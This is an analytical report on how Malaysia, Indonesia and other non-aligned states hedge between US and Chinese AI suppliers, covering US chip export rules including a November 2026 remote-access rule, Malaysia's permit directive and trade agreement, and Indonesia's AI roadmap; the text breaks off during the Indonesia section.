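# How Malaysia, Indonesia, Brazil and Other Non-Aligned States Hedge Between US and Chinese AI

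## What hedging means, and the terms the United States and China set

In international relations, hedging means keeping useful ties with two rival powers so that a break with either does limited damage. Many governments now hedge in artificial intelligence by buying American chips, admitting Chinese companies and models, and putting some money into their own computing capacity. Malaysia, Indonesia, Brazil, the Gulf monarchies and many members of the African Union do this to varying degrees. These states are non-aligned in the loose sense that they have no exclusive commitment to Washington or Beijing, whether or not they belong to the Non-Aligned Movement, which dates from the Cold War.

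The United States explicitly aims to dominate AI, and it controls exports of the most sought-after chips. On 16 November 2026 it released a rule that requires licences for advanced chips bound for five countries, including Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil. Critics of such measures expect them to drive buyers to China. Supporters expect the opposite, because countries that need American chips have a reason to meet American conditions. Governments may also carry on much as before.

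### Hedging, siding and self-reliance

Much of the academic literature on hedging grew out of realism, which explains states' behavior by power and by fear of other states' power. In that view, hedging is a temporary defense for smaller countries, which must eventually choose a side as the rivalry hardens. Laïdi and Tiberghien (2026) dispute this in *The Hedgers*. They compare India, Indonesia, Vietnam, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Qatar, South Africa and Brazil, which they chose using eight measures, including trade exposure to both powers, financial resources and military strength. They argue that these states use the rivalry to gain autonomy and money as well as to insure themselves, and that this changes the great powers' incentives. Malaysia is not one of the eight, but Laïdi and Tiberghien list it among the countries to which part of their analysis could apply.

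A state sides with a power when it gives up valuable dealings with that power's rival because the power objects to them. A hedger can lean heavily toward one power without doing this. Laïdi and Tiberghien, for example, describe states that benefit from American military support while increasing their economic ties with China. A large purchase of American chips therefore doesn't prove that a state has sided with the United States, though a promise to exclude the Chinese technology company Huawei in return for the chips would be much better evidence.

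Self-reliance means needing neither power, and in AI it is mostly an aspiration. Governments use the phrase "sovereign AI" for infrastructure or models that a state can run or steer itself, but the degree of control varies widely. A state may control its national language model, for example, but run it on rented American servers. Some domestic capacity still strengthens a hedge. Brazil and India, for instance, have built national digital payment systems that work independently of the United States.

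Laïdi and Tiberghien saw no single pattern in how hedging states responded to pressure from the second Trump administration. Vietnam and Indonesia accommodated US demands because they depend on trade with the United States. The Gulf states went along with very large financial demands. India, Brazil and South Africa resisted, and hedged toward Russia and China. These differences are a good reason not to expect every country to respond in the same way. But the evidence is about tariffs and money and predates the November 2026 rule, and dependence on a supplier of chips may work differently from dependence on an export market.

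### Hedging layer by layer

An AI service depends on several layers, called the AI stack, which run from energy and data centres at the bottom through chips, cloud computing and models to applications at the top. Technically, a country can buy some layers from American suppliers and others from Chinese ones. A health ministry, for example, could rent space in a data centre with Chinese investors, fill it with chips from the American company Nvidia, and run a Chinese open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run on their own machines. Local programmers could write the application.

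A sensible hedger would worry more about losing access to chips than to new models. If Chinese companies stopped releasing models, the ministry would keep the copy it already had. If Washington blocked chip sales, the ministry's installed chips would keep working, but it could not replace them or add more.

The layers are also less separate in law than in engineering. The conditions US export rules place on a chip depend on who owns the company buying it and, since November 2026, on who rents computing time from that company. A country's choice at one layer can therefore cut off its supply at another. Most of the argument about US policy is over how far Washington has used that power, and its approach has been unsteady since January 2025.

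### From the Diffusion Rule to the export programme

On 15 January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, published the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule was the Biden administration's attempt at a worldwide system, and it sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies could buy advanced chips with few limits, while countries under a US arms embargo, including China, remained shut out. All other countries, including Malaysia, Indonesia, Brazil and the Gulf states, were in the middle tier, with a national ceiling equal to roughly 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips through 2027. The rule also controlled the weights, or trained parameters, of certain advanced closed models.

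The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. One reason it gave was that the rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by downgrading them to a second tier. Industry and several US partners had also protested, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide to the later rule by the law firm Morrison Foerster. BIS promised a replacement but did not specify what form it would take.

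In July 2025 the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*, which called for exporting the full American AI stack to countries willing to join an American AI alliance and warned that unmet demand would send those countries to rivals. The US government has thus made the same argument as its critics, that American refusals push countries toward China. An executive order that month directed the Commerce Department to set up an export programme.

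The programme is now called the American SI Exports Program. "SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", which US government documents now use instead of "AI" under a later executive order. As Stan reported in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (2026), each group of companies had to offer a package covering every layer, from hardware and data to models, security and applications. US commercial diplomats present the packages to foreign buyers as a menu. A chosen package gets faster export-control review, priority in talks between governments and priority referral for federal financing.

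Companies submitted 78 applications to the programme between April and June 2026, and on 16 November Commerce picked 33 consortia under 19 lead companies. Selection brings government support but not an export contract (IANS, *Indian American-led firms in US AI export push*, 2026). A second route opened on 30 November for groups that want to pursue one particular deal without offering the whole stack. Commerce seems to be admitting that few customers want to buy everything at once, as one would expect of hedgers. Winter-Levy and Tawil warned in June, in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (2026), that the programme could end up approving deals that industry would pursue anyway. If it does, a long list of sales would be weak evidence of American influence.

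Larger deals have come through bilateral bargaining. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026), from November, covers chip exports worth tens of billions of dollars.

### Chinese subsidiaries abroad: the guidance of May 2026

Dropping the Diffusion Rule left it unclear whether an older licensing requirement still applied to the most powerful class of chips. Since 17 November 2023, exporters had needed a licence to supply advanced chips to any company with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China or another arms-embargoed country. This applied wherever the company itself was located, so a Chinese firm's subsidiary in Malaysia was covered. For the most powerful class of chips, the Diffusion Rule moved this requirement into a new worldwide licensing provision, which BIS then stopped enforcing.

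On 31 May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security confirmed in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that sales to Chinese-owned entities anywhere outside the United States still needed a licence. It also said that, "until further notice", the guidance did not require bona fide data-centre operators to stop using or servicing their chips.

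US export rules restricted selling chips to China but not renting out access to them remotely. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), traces this gap to January 2009, when BIS issued an opinion that export rules do not cover providing computing capacity through the cloud. BIS reaffirmed that position in 2014. A Chinese company could therefore use a Malaysian data centre to rent chips that no exporter could send to Shanghai without a licence. This remote access gave Southeast Asian data centres a market and their governments a practical way to serve both the United States and China.

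### The November 2026 rule, step by step

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released the text of its new rule on 16 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster, the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, published the rule on 19 November, and it took effect the same day. As an interim final rule, it is binding while BIS takes public comments until 19 January 2027. Unusually, BIS's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the text as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council.

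The first part of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) covers rented computing power. A supplier anywhere in the world needs a licence if it knows that its advanced chips will go into a data centre that provides a "significant volume" of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or Country Group D:5. Group D:5 is the US list of arms-embargoed countries, which includes China. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), the measure of chip power in US export rules. The bureau will judge applications case by case. Recommendation systems like those that online shops and social media companies run are exempt.

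Splitting the work between buildings does not necessarily avoid the threshold. Morrison Foerster explains that BIS adds up the computing power of "linked" data centres, meaning sites that share resources and balance workloads as one system. A data centre that starts with other customers and later takes on Chinese ones also needs a licence for the change of use. Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Otherwise they face future export restrictions.

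The second part, which applies by destination, now requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, on the ground that these countries present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Diversion means sending controlled goods to an unauthorised user or country. US officials suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company, of diverting Nvidia chips. The Secretary of Commerce can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the National Security Adviser. The rule also restores older licence requirements for other country groups, one of which includes the Gulf states.

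Chips for companies headquartered in the United States are exempt from the five-country requirement, on condition of regular reporting. Stan, in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026), says the exempt companies must report monthly, whereas Morrison Foerster say the duty falls on whoever exports or transfers the chips. The exemption matters for sovereign AI because it means the rule favours American ownership of the cloud layer as well as American chips. An American cloud company can equip a data centre in Indonesia without the licence an Indonesian company would need.

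Governments that ignore smuggling could also face penalties, including restrictions on unrelated trade. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion". Its possible responses include import restrictions, new licence requirements for chips, a lower status in the export-control system, and temporary export bans on the foreign firms involved or their addition to the Entity List, the US list of organisations that cannot receive controlled goods without a licence.

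The rule's remaining parts tighten checks on the factories that make and package advanced chips, and formally repeal the Diffusion Rule. The administration had rejected the Diffusion Rule partly because it offended second-tier countries, but the new rule puts five of those countries on a separate list.

### How many chips is 12 million TPP?

TPP combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it handles. The formula is

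TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length,

where MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions. One such operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third. Chip makers usually count it as two operations, so the 2 in the formula is already in their advertised speeds, and TPP is simply advertised speed times bit length.

Take the SXM version of Nvidia's H100. Nvidia's specifications list 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second with "sparsity", a shortcut that skips certain zeros, which makes 1,979 trillion without it. Export rules use the figure without sparsity. The chip's TPP is therefore 1,979 × 8 = 15,832, and

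12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 757.96.

So 758 H100s, or about 95 standard eight-chip servers, cross the threshold. It takes 334 of Nvidia's newer B200s, each of which performs about 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations per second and has a TPP of 36,000.

The threshold of 758 H100s is low. Each chip draws up to 700 watts, so together they need a little over half a megawatt before cooling and other equipment, while large AI data centres run to hundreds of megawatts. The threshold leaves room for a Chinese company's local office or a modest service for local users, but not for the large rental contracts on which some data-centre operators in the region have built their business.

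### What China offers

China's offer reaches most countries through companies, and the models are the easiest part to accept. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and others publish open-weight models that a ministry, bank or start-up can download, adapt to a local language and run on its own hardware. The models are usually free, though users pay for computing. Huawei sells its Ascend AI chips and, like Alibaba, runs cloud services in Southeast Asia and elsewhere. Chinese firms also invest in data centres abroad, for local customers and for their own use.

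The diplomatic part is newer. Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and on 16 July 2026 representatives of 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish it, with its headquarters in the city. *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, names Indonesia among the founding members, along with Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan and Russia. Stan's *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (2026) likewise describes a treaty for an intergovernmental body. Indonesia's signature is a clear diplomatic gain for Beijing but weak evidence that Indonesia is siding with China, because the aims Xinhua reports are general, such as cooperation, safety and fairness, and include no promise to buy Chinese technology or refuse American technology.

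China asks little of governments in return for its AI models. Users accept the developer's licence and need no approval from Beijing. Hardware and cloud services bring heavier commitments. Most AI software runs most easily on Nvidia's chips, so a customer who switches to Huawei's Ascend chips has to adapt its code and then relies on Huawei for tools, repairs and upgrades. In diplomacy, China seeks members for its institutions and a larger say over global AI rules. China's demands are vaguer than the American ones and therefore easier to accept, though a country that depends heavily on Huawei's system might find it just as hard to leave as an American one.

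Washington has also made Chinese hardware riskier to use. In May 2025 BIS warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world could violate US export controls. A country that tried to hedge by using both Nvidia and Huawei chips would have to consider that legal risk.

The greatest weakness of China's offer is the supply of computing power. Chinese AI companies still go to great lengths to get Nvidia chips, which suggests that domestic chips don't meet their needs. Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, found that renting abroad and buying permitted cards were both becoming harder, with black-market prices for a rack of Nvidia's B300 chips as high as $2.8 million. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of work by the chip research firm of that name, puts the restricted Nvidia chips that have reached China at more than 1.5 gigawatts.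 The United States itself supplies some of the demand. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register opened case-by-case review for exports of H200-class chips, on condition that shipments of a product to China and Macau stay within half the volume sold for use in the United States. This evidence about Chinese supply is indirect, since none of it counts Huawei's output. But with this much unmet demand at home, China is poorly placed to equip Malaysia or Brazil on a large scale. Its models face no such limit, because downloading a model doesn't reduce the supply.

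### What would count as a push, a pull or neither

The claim that US policy pushes countries toward China is true only if governments or their companies replace something American with something Chinese because of an American restriction. If a buyer in one of the five countries ordered Huawei chips after BIS had refused or delayed a licence for Nvidia chips, that would be strong evidence. Growing use of Chinese models would be much weaker evidence, because free and capable models attract users whatever BIS does.

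The claim that US policy draws countries toward the United States requires evidence that they gave up something China could offer. A government might bar Huawei from its data centres, turn away Chinese tenants it would have liked to keep, or commit to an American package at every layer of the AI stack. Stricter policing of chip smuggling is harder to interpret. Malaysia's permit rule for chip exports, for example, might show deference to Washington or simply protect the country's own supply.

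"Neither" should also require positive evidence, or it will become the default conclusion whenever the evidence is thin. It would gain support if a government kept signing agreements with both powers after the rule, or if it built its own capacity or found suppliers in third countries in response. India and South Africa also hedge but are not among the five, so if the mix of suppliers in Indonesia and Brazil changes no faster than in India and South Africa, the rule probably made little difference.

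Companies have reacted faster than governments. AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis tracks $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies have delayed or cancelled since the rule. The figure measures disruption, which could lead to a turn to Huawei, a sale to an American cloud company or a few months of waiting for a licence.

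## Malaysia: chip permits, data centres and Chinese investment

Malaysian data centres depend on American chips, and many earn their money by renting computing power to Chinese customers. This left Malaysia badly exposed to the November 2026 rule.

### The boom and its Chinese customers

Teoh (2026), in *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling*, reports that approved data-centre investment in Malaysia rose from RM1.25 billion in 2021 to RM95.8 billion in the first half of 2026, when it made up 43.9% of all approved investment. Mustaffa's *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026) puts the total for the first nine months of 2026, including cloud computing, at RM123.5 billion (about US$30 billion) across 86 projects, or 35.2% of all approvals. That leaves about RM28 billion for the third quarter, down from an average of RM48 billion in the first two. One large project can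 dominate a quarter, so the drop may mean little, but the boom could have been slowing before Washington acted.

The minister of investment, trade and industry, Johari Abdul Ghani, said in early November that Malaysia had 117 data centres with a combined maximum demand of about 23.5 gigawatts. These are approved projects, some still under construction, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026). Teoh puts the industry's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts, about 6% of the maximum. A former manager of a Malaysian project told Mustaffa that operators may reserve electricity long before they need it, to lock in the price, and may set aside half for Chinese clients. He thought that up to half of the future capacity already under contract in Southeast Asia might never materialise because of the new US rules.

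Teoh cites industry estimates that about half of the 1.4 gigawatts serves the Chinese market. Nvidia requires its cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49% of their services. Some of the Chinese business is not at risk, because some data centres host social media and online shopping, and the US rule exempts recommendation systems. But the rule's threshold is so low that a Malaysian site training models for a large Chinese company would almost certainly exceed it.

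Across all sectors, American investors accounted for about RM60 billion of approved investment in the first nine months of 2026, and Chinese and Singaporean investors for about RM38 billion each. These figures understate China's importance to the data centres because they don't include what Chinese companies spend on renting computing power. The United States is also a major market for Malaysian goods, and trade between the two countries rose 39.6% to RM378.7 billion over the same nine months, according to The Star's *Malaysia-US trade rises despite additional tariffs, says Johari* (2026).

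### The Huawei announcement of May 2025

The Malaysian government came closest to embracing Chinese AI hardware on 19 May 2025, when Teo Nie Ching, the deputy communications minister, announced that Malaysia would run Huawei's Ascend AI servers at national scale. Teo said that 3,000 units would be in place by 2026 and that the Chinese company DeepSeek would provide a model. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, treated the news as proof that the full Chinese AI stack had arrived and that American companies needed freedom to compete with it.

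A day later Teo's office withdrew her remarks about Huawei without giving a reason. The Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry (MITI) then described the project as a private venture that the government had neither developed nor endorsed. Huawei said it had not sold any Ascend chips in Malaysia.

The retreat looks like a response to American pressure, because it came about a week after the BIS warning about Ascend chips, but a junior minister may simply have oversold a private project. The episode also doesn't show that US restrictions had pushed Malaysia toward Huawei. The plan may have taken shape while Malaysia still faced a possible cap on its purchases of American chips under the Diffusion Rule, but Teo did not present it as a replacement for chips that Malaysia couldn't buy. The retreat concerned hardware, so any Malaysian company could still download DeepSeek's open-weight models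 and run them on Nvidia chips.

### The permit directive of July 2025

Two months later, Malaysia began requiring permits for all exports, transshipments and transits of high-performance American AI chips. Bernama's *MITI Imposes Permit Requirement On US-Origin AI Chip Exports, Transshipments* reports that the ministry announced the rule on 14 July 2025. Transshipment means moving goods through a country on the way to their final destination.

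The legal text is narrower than the announcement. Directive No. 1/2025 is based on section 12 of the Strategic Trade Act 2010, a law meant to stop the spread of weapons of mass destruction. This "catch-all" section lets the government control goods that are not on its Strategic Items List if someone might use them for such weapons. An exporter who knows of or has reasonable grounds to suspect such a use must notify the authorities at least 30 days before moving the chips. Officials then decide whether to allow the shipment, and the exporter must obtain a permit.

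A trader who sends Nvidia servers to a Chinese online shop and has no reason to suspect a link to weapons would therefore have nothing to report. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips* (2025), a Malaysian law firm's guide, reaches this conclusion from a plain reading of the text, but adds that MITI might still demand notice in every case. The law firm Baker McKenzie also thought it unclear how far MITI would scrutinise sales to Chinese technology companies for ordinary AI use. The directive does cover transactions with anyone engaged in weapons activities, which could matter if a Chinese buyer has military ties.

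In other respects the directive is broader than the announcement. It applies to chips from any country, while MITI spoke only of American ones. Its main chip category copies the US definition, and it exempts chips not meant for data centres if their TPP is below 4,800. A company that knowingly breaks the rule faces a fine of up to RM20 million. An individual who does so faces a fine of up to RM10 million, up to ten years in prison, or both. According to Baker McKenzie, applicants for a permit must also show a re-export licence from the chips' country of origin. For American chips, BIS decides whether to grant that licence, so Malaysia is using its own penalties to help enforce a US decision.

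MITI called the directive a stopgap while it considered adding American AI chips to the Strategic Items List. A listing would close the gap in the text, because listed goods need a permit whatever their intended use. It is unclear whether the ministry has listed them or whether prosecutors have brought a case under the directive. Sixteen months later, Teoh still described the July 2025 permit requirement as the rule in force and mentioned no prosecution.

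The directive's larger omission is that it doesn't cover chips that stay in Malaysia. A company can import Nvidia chips without a Malaysian licence, install them in Johor, the state at the centre of the boom, and rent them to Chinese customers without exporting anything the directive covers. Malaysian rules don't require data centres to disclose their end users either. The government restricted smuggling, which had brought the country little benefit and caused trouble with Washington, but it didn't restrict the rental business.

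### The trade agreement that never took effect

The United States also sought Malaysian cooperation by treaty. President Donald Trump and Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, signed the Agreement on Reciprocal Trade in Kuala Lumpur on 26 October 2025. The accompanying US tariff on Malaysian goods was 19%, with some products exempt.

In Article 5.2 of the agreement, whose text the American Presidency Project has published, Malaysia promises to "align with all unilateral export controls in force by the United States" and to ensure that its companies don't backfill by supplying what American companies may not. It also promises to cooperate in restricting transactions with organisations on the US Entity List, and to explore a system for screening foreign investment. In return, the United States says only that it "may" take Malaysia's cooperation into account when it administers its own export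 controls.

MITI's *Frequently Asked Questions About the Malaysia–USA's Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* (2025) plays down these commitments, describing Article 5.2 as merely an agreement to cooperate on sensitive technology, subject to Malaysian law. It omits Malaysia's promise to align with US controls. The article does say that Malaysia will act through its "domestic regulatory process", but this governs how Malaysia aligns. If the agreement were in effect, Washington could argue that Malaysia had to support the limits on Chinese tenants in the November 2026 rule. Malaysia could reply that "in force" meant the controls that existed when the two countries signed.

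For now the argument is hypothetical. The agreement takes effect only after both governments certify in writing that they have completed their legal procedures, and Malaysia held off on certifying. Fulcrum's *Malaysia-US Agreement on Reciprocal Tariffs* attributes the delay to a domestic backlash over the deal's imbalances and its effect on sovereignty, and says that Johari signalled in December 2025 that he wanted to renegotiate. On 20 February 2026, the US Supreme Court struck down the emergency tariffs on which the agreement was based. Johari called the agreement "null and void" in March, according to The Star's *ART is 'null and void', Johari confirms after Supreme Court ruling* (2026).

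However, neither government had issued a written notice terminating the agreement, according to RANE's *Kuala Lumpur declares trade deal null and void* (2026). In July, Johari promised to consult members of parliament before deciding on ratification, according to The Star's *MPs to be engaged before US trade pact ratification, says Johari* (2026). The agreement therefore appears to remain signed but not in force, and its export-control clauses don't bind Malaysia.

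Both governments still use the agreement as a bargaining tool. On 25 November 2026 the US Trade Representative proposed additional tariffs of up to 18% on Malaysian goods over excess production. Malaysiakini's *'You promised us 19pct'* (2026) reports that the rate could rise to 25% if Washington finds the talks and Malaysia's commitments under the agreement unsatisfactory. Malaysia could therefore face higher tariffs for ignoring commitments that have no legal force. Johari insists that total tariffs must not exceed the agreed 19%. Only a separate 10% tariff over forced labour is in effect so far, and the US will set the final rate in the first quarter of 2027.

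### From stalled loans to the Megaspeed blacklisting

By 13 November, three days before BIS released the new chip rule, banking executives had told Teoh that about half of all financing deals for planned Malaysian data centres had stalled and that they expected delays of up to six months. Lenders were waiting for Washington's decision because a data centre that can't get chips has no computing power to rent out.

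They were also worried about Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company under US and Singaporean investigation over suspected chip diversion. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had just resigned after a scandal over his ties to a Megaspeed officer. YTL Power, which owns an important Malaysian data-centre operator, lost RM5.5 billion that week, an eighth of its market value, as investors tried to work out how much of its business came from Megaspeed. Megaspeed says it takes US export law very seriously and is willing to cooperate with the US government.

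On 10 November Johari said that Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian arm, was not under investigation because there was no credible evidence or formal foreign request. Two days later he said that if the company had bought chips for its own use in data centres, he couldn't see which law would apply. The next day MITI was more cautious, denying that it had cleared the company and saying it was checking with customs whether any chips had left the country.

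Johari also proposed a law that would fill part of the legal gap. AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) reports that anyone applying to build a data centre would have to disclose the operator, the location and the number of AI chips they plan to bring in. This would give Malaysia a record of where chips are supposed to be. Johari didn't list the customers who rent the chips, although the US rule is mainly about them.

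After BIS released the rule, Johari said data-centre operators should comply, as AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) reported. He also asked Washington to clarify the licensing requirements and the treatment of services to third parties. He did not threaten retaliation or suggest that Malaysia would buy Chinese chips instead.

On 24 November the United States added Megaspeed and six related entities in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand to the Entity List. Three of the entries, including Speedmatrix, are under Malaysia. In response, MITI had the Malaysian Investment Development Authority tell data centres not to host the seven entities, lease them space or provide them with services. The instruction went further than the listing, which restricts only supplies of controlled goods. It is uncertain how binding the instruction is, as Mustaffa describes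 a notification from an investment agency, whereas The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026) calls it an order.

### What Anwar accepted on 1 December

Johari told parliament on 1 December that Malaysia couldn't enforce American controls without knowing who was importing the chips, and that he had asked Washington to "give us a list". The request is reasonable, since exporters to Malaysia must now name their buyers when they apply to BIS for licences, but it leaves much of the work to the Americans. Malaysia could require its own licence for importing AI chips, but has not done so.

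Anwar addressed parliament the same day. The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) quotes him as accepting a US condition that American companies may export the chips they make in Malaysia only to the United States. He refused any condition that would bar companies from China or elsewhere from investing in Malaysia and making chips for their own markets. He said he had conveyed this position to Trump at a recent meeting in Manila, and to the US secretary of state and the US trade representative.

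The condition Anwar described is not in the November 2026 rule, despite the headline. The rule governs advanced chips that enter Malaysia and the Chinese companies that rent computing power there, while Anwar was talking about where factories in Malaysia may sell their output. In that statement, he therefore neither accepted nor rejected the limits on Chinese tenants. Read literally, the condition would be drastic for a country whose chip factories supply customers around the world, and Anwar said it was subject to existing agreements. He may have been describing a point in the tariff talks, or conflating two issues.

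Anwar appears to have refused because he wants Chinese companies to be free to build factories in Malaysia, even if American companies there operate under American conditions. He said that if China imposed similar conditions on its own companies, that would be a matter for the companies, not his government. Under this form of hedging, each investor follows its home country's rules and Malaysia hosts them all. That could work for factories, but it works much less well for data centres, where the chips may be American and the tenant Chinese.

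### Compliance under pressure, or as little as possible?

Malaysia could simply be complying under pressure. Its restrictions have tended to follow American moves. It retreated from Huawei days after the BIS warning, AsiaOne links the permit directive to pressure from Washington, and MITI told data centres to shun Megaspeed once the company was on the Entity List. The pending tariffs give the government a strong reason to keep cooperating. Johari said in The Star's *US tariff on Malaysian goods could reach 28%* (2026) that total US tariffs could reach that level if the proposed 18% is added to the existing 10%.

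But Malaysia has given up very little Chinese business that it wanted to keep, as it would have had to do if it were giving in to US pressure. It said a Huawei project was never its own, and it cut off seven companies that the United States had already blacklisted.

Malaysia's record fits better with a government that does as little as it can while keeping both American and Chinese investors. This would explain why it policed chip exports but not rentals, why it left the trade agreement unratified, and why Anwar defended Chinese investment during tariff talks. Johari even made his case for the 19% ceiling to reporters after a ceremony for the Malaysian assembly plant of BYD, the Chinese carmaker, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Malaysia to seek 19% US tariff ceiling in talks until March 2027* (2026).

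This explanation doesn't fit all the evidence either. The instruction on Megaspeed went beyond the minimum, and the proposed monitoring law may too. Some of what looks like strategy could also be weak administration, because a ministry that doesn't know who imports chips would struggle to police the trade even if it wanted to.

Neither explanation involves a turn to China. Malaysia has not replaced American chips with Huawei's since the rule took effect, and its officials have been asking Washington how to comply. Chinese customers may still leave, but Malaysia would then do less business with China, the opposite of what critics of US policy predict.

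Malaysia faces a harder test in February 2027, the licence deadline for data centres with large Chinese tenants. Washington is due to settle the tariff rate at about the same time. If Malaysia makes operators name their customers and drop unlicensed Chinese tenants, it will give up business that it has so far protected. If its new law only requires chips to be counted and leaves oversight of the tenants to BIS, Malaysia will still be doing the minimum.

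## Indonesia and Brazil: national AI plans that depend on foreign chips

Malaysia earns much of its data-centre income from foreign tenants. Indonesia and Brazil want such tenants too, but their governments also have national AI plans meant to serve their own populations, about 285 million people in Indonesia and 213 million in Brazil. Neither country makes advanced AI chips. In July 2026 an Indonesian deputy minister said the country was "nowhere" in the global AI supply chain (Juwita, *Indonesia 'nowhere' in global AI supply chain, deputy minister says*, 2026).

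### Indonesia's roadmap and the companies ahead of it

In August 2025 Indonesia's Ministry of Communication and Digital Affairs published a draft national AI roadmap. It proposed a sovereign AI fund for 2027 to 2029, mainly under the state investment fund Danantara, but didn't say how much money the fund would need. In June 2026 the ministry sent the State Secretariat two draft presidential regulations, one on AI ethics and one on a roadmap for 2026 to 2029, according to Juwita's *Govt under pressure from US Big Tech as AI rules near launch* (2026). It is unclear whether President Prabowo Subianto has signed them. Until the fund has money, companies will decide most of what Indonesia builds.

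The telecoms operator Indosat has gone furthest. In April 2024 it announced plans with Nvidia for a $200 million AI centre in Surakarta, in Central Java. Its subsidiary Lintasarta rents out Nvidia chips under the name GPU Merdeka ("merdeka" is Indonesian for "independent"). Indosat and GoTo, a ride-hailing and payments group, also released Sahabat-AI, a family of open Indonesian-language models. It is Indonesia's best-known national model, but its first versions were adapted from two American ones, Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma 2. Among American cloud companies, Microsoft has committed $1.7 billion to Indonesia over four years and Amazon $5 billion over 15 years.

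Chinese companies compete hardest in cloud services. Alibaba opened its first Indonesian data centre in 2018, and Huawei launched its cloud service there in 2022. In 2024, GoTo signed a long-term agreement with Alibaba Cloud and released an AI model built on American ones. Alibaba was a GoTo shareholder, which probably helped it win the agreement.

The government encourages this mixture. In July 2026 Airlangga Hartarto, the coordinating minister for economic affairs, asked Huawei to invest in AI and cloud infrastructure and called it a "vital strategic partner". He also invited ByteDance, TikTok's owner, to consider opening an AI research centre. Antara News' *Indonesia invites Huawei, ByteDance to boost AI cooperation* (2026) mentions no new commitment from either company.

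The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that Indosat had bought 32 racks of Nvidia servers, with about 2,300 Blackwell chips, for around $100 million, and that INF Tech, a Shanghai company, was to rent them to train AI models. The deal was apparently legal, since US rules did not yet cover remote access. At 36,000 TPP per chip, the racks total about 83 million TPP, nearly seven times the threshold in the November 2026 rule. To keep serving a customer of that size, Indosat would need a US licence by 17 February 2027.

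Gulf investors are also involved. Damac, a Dubai property group, announced a $2.3 billion AI data centre in Jakarta in 2025, and Qatar's Ooredoo shares control of Indosat with CK Hutchison of Hong Kong. CK Hutchison's stake could complicate Indosat's chip purchases. The Bureau of Industry and Security now expects chip exporters to check their customers for direct or indirect Chinese ownership, and US export controls treat Hong Kong as part of China, as Morrison Foerster notes. The stake doesn't make Indosat a Chinese company, but a cautious exporter would want to know who controls it.

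### Agreements with both powers

In January 2025, Indonesia joined BRICS, the group of emerging economies that includes China and Brazil. That July, it agreed to cooperate with the United States on export controls and investment security, as part of a deal that set a 19% US tariff on Indonesian goods. The two governments signed the full Agreement on Reciprocal Trade on 19 February 2026, one day before the US Supreme Court struck down the emergency tariffs that had led to the deal.

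Under Article 3, Indonesia promises not to impose discriminatory digital services taxes on American companies and to ease cross-border data flows, according to Antara News' *Indonesia sees room for both China and US AI initiatives* (2026). Indonesia must also consult the United States before entering digital trade pacts that could jeopardise American interests, as Yuniar reported in *Indonesia’s AI ambitions test US-China balancing act* (2026).

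It is unclear whether the agreement has legally taken effect. Malaysia's trade minister declared his country's version void after the court ruling, but in July Airlangga still described Indonesia's as part of the two countries' digital cooperation. He was speaking in Shanghai, where Indonesia had just signed up to the World AI Cooperation Organization. Analysts told Yuniar that signing up might test the consultation clause.

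Airlangga pointed out that Indonesia was also in talks about Pax Silica, a US State Department initiative on AI and supply-chain security, and said the Chinese and American schemes were "not necessarily at odds". He may be right, but joining Pax Silica might not help Indonesia much. Singapore is a member, but BIS still put it on the list of five countries.

### Jakarta's response to the November 2026 rule

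Indonesia began by reviewing the rule's effects while analysts warned of harm to investment and operations, according to CNA's *US AI chip export curbs* (2026). Antara News' *Indonesia prepares 3 measures to address US AI chip export controls* (2026) describes three measures that the communications and digital minister, Meutya Hafid, announced on 27 November. Ministries would agree on a national position, the government would keep enforcing its rules against misuse of data centres, and officials would ask Washington to clarify the licensing requirements.

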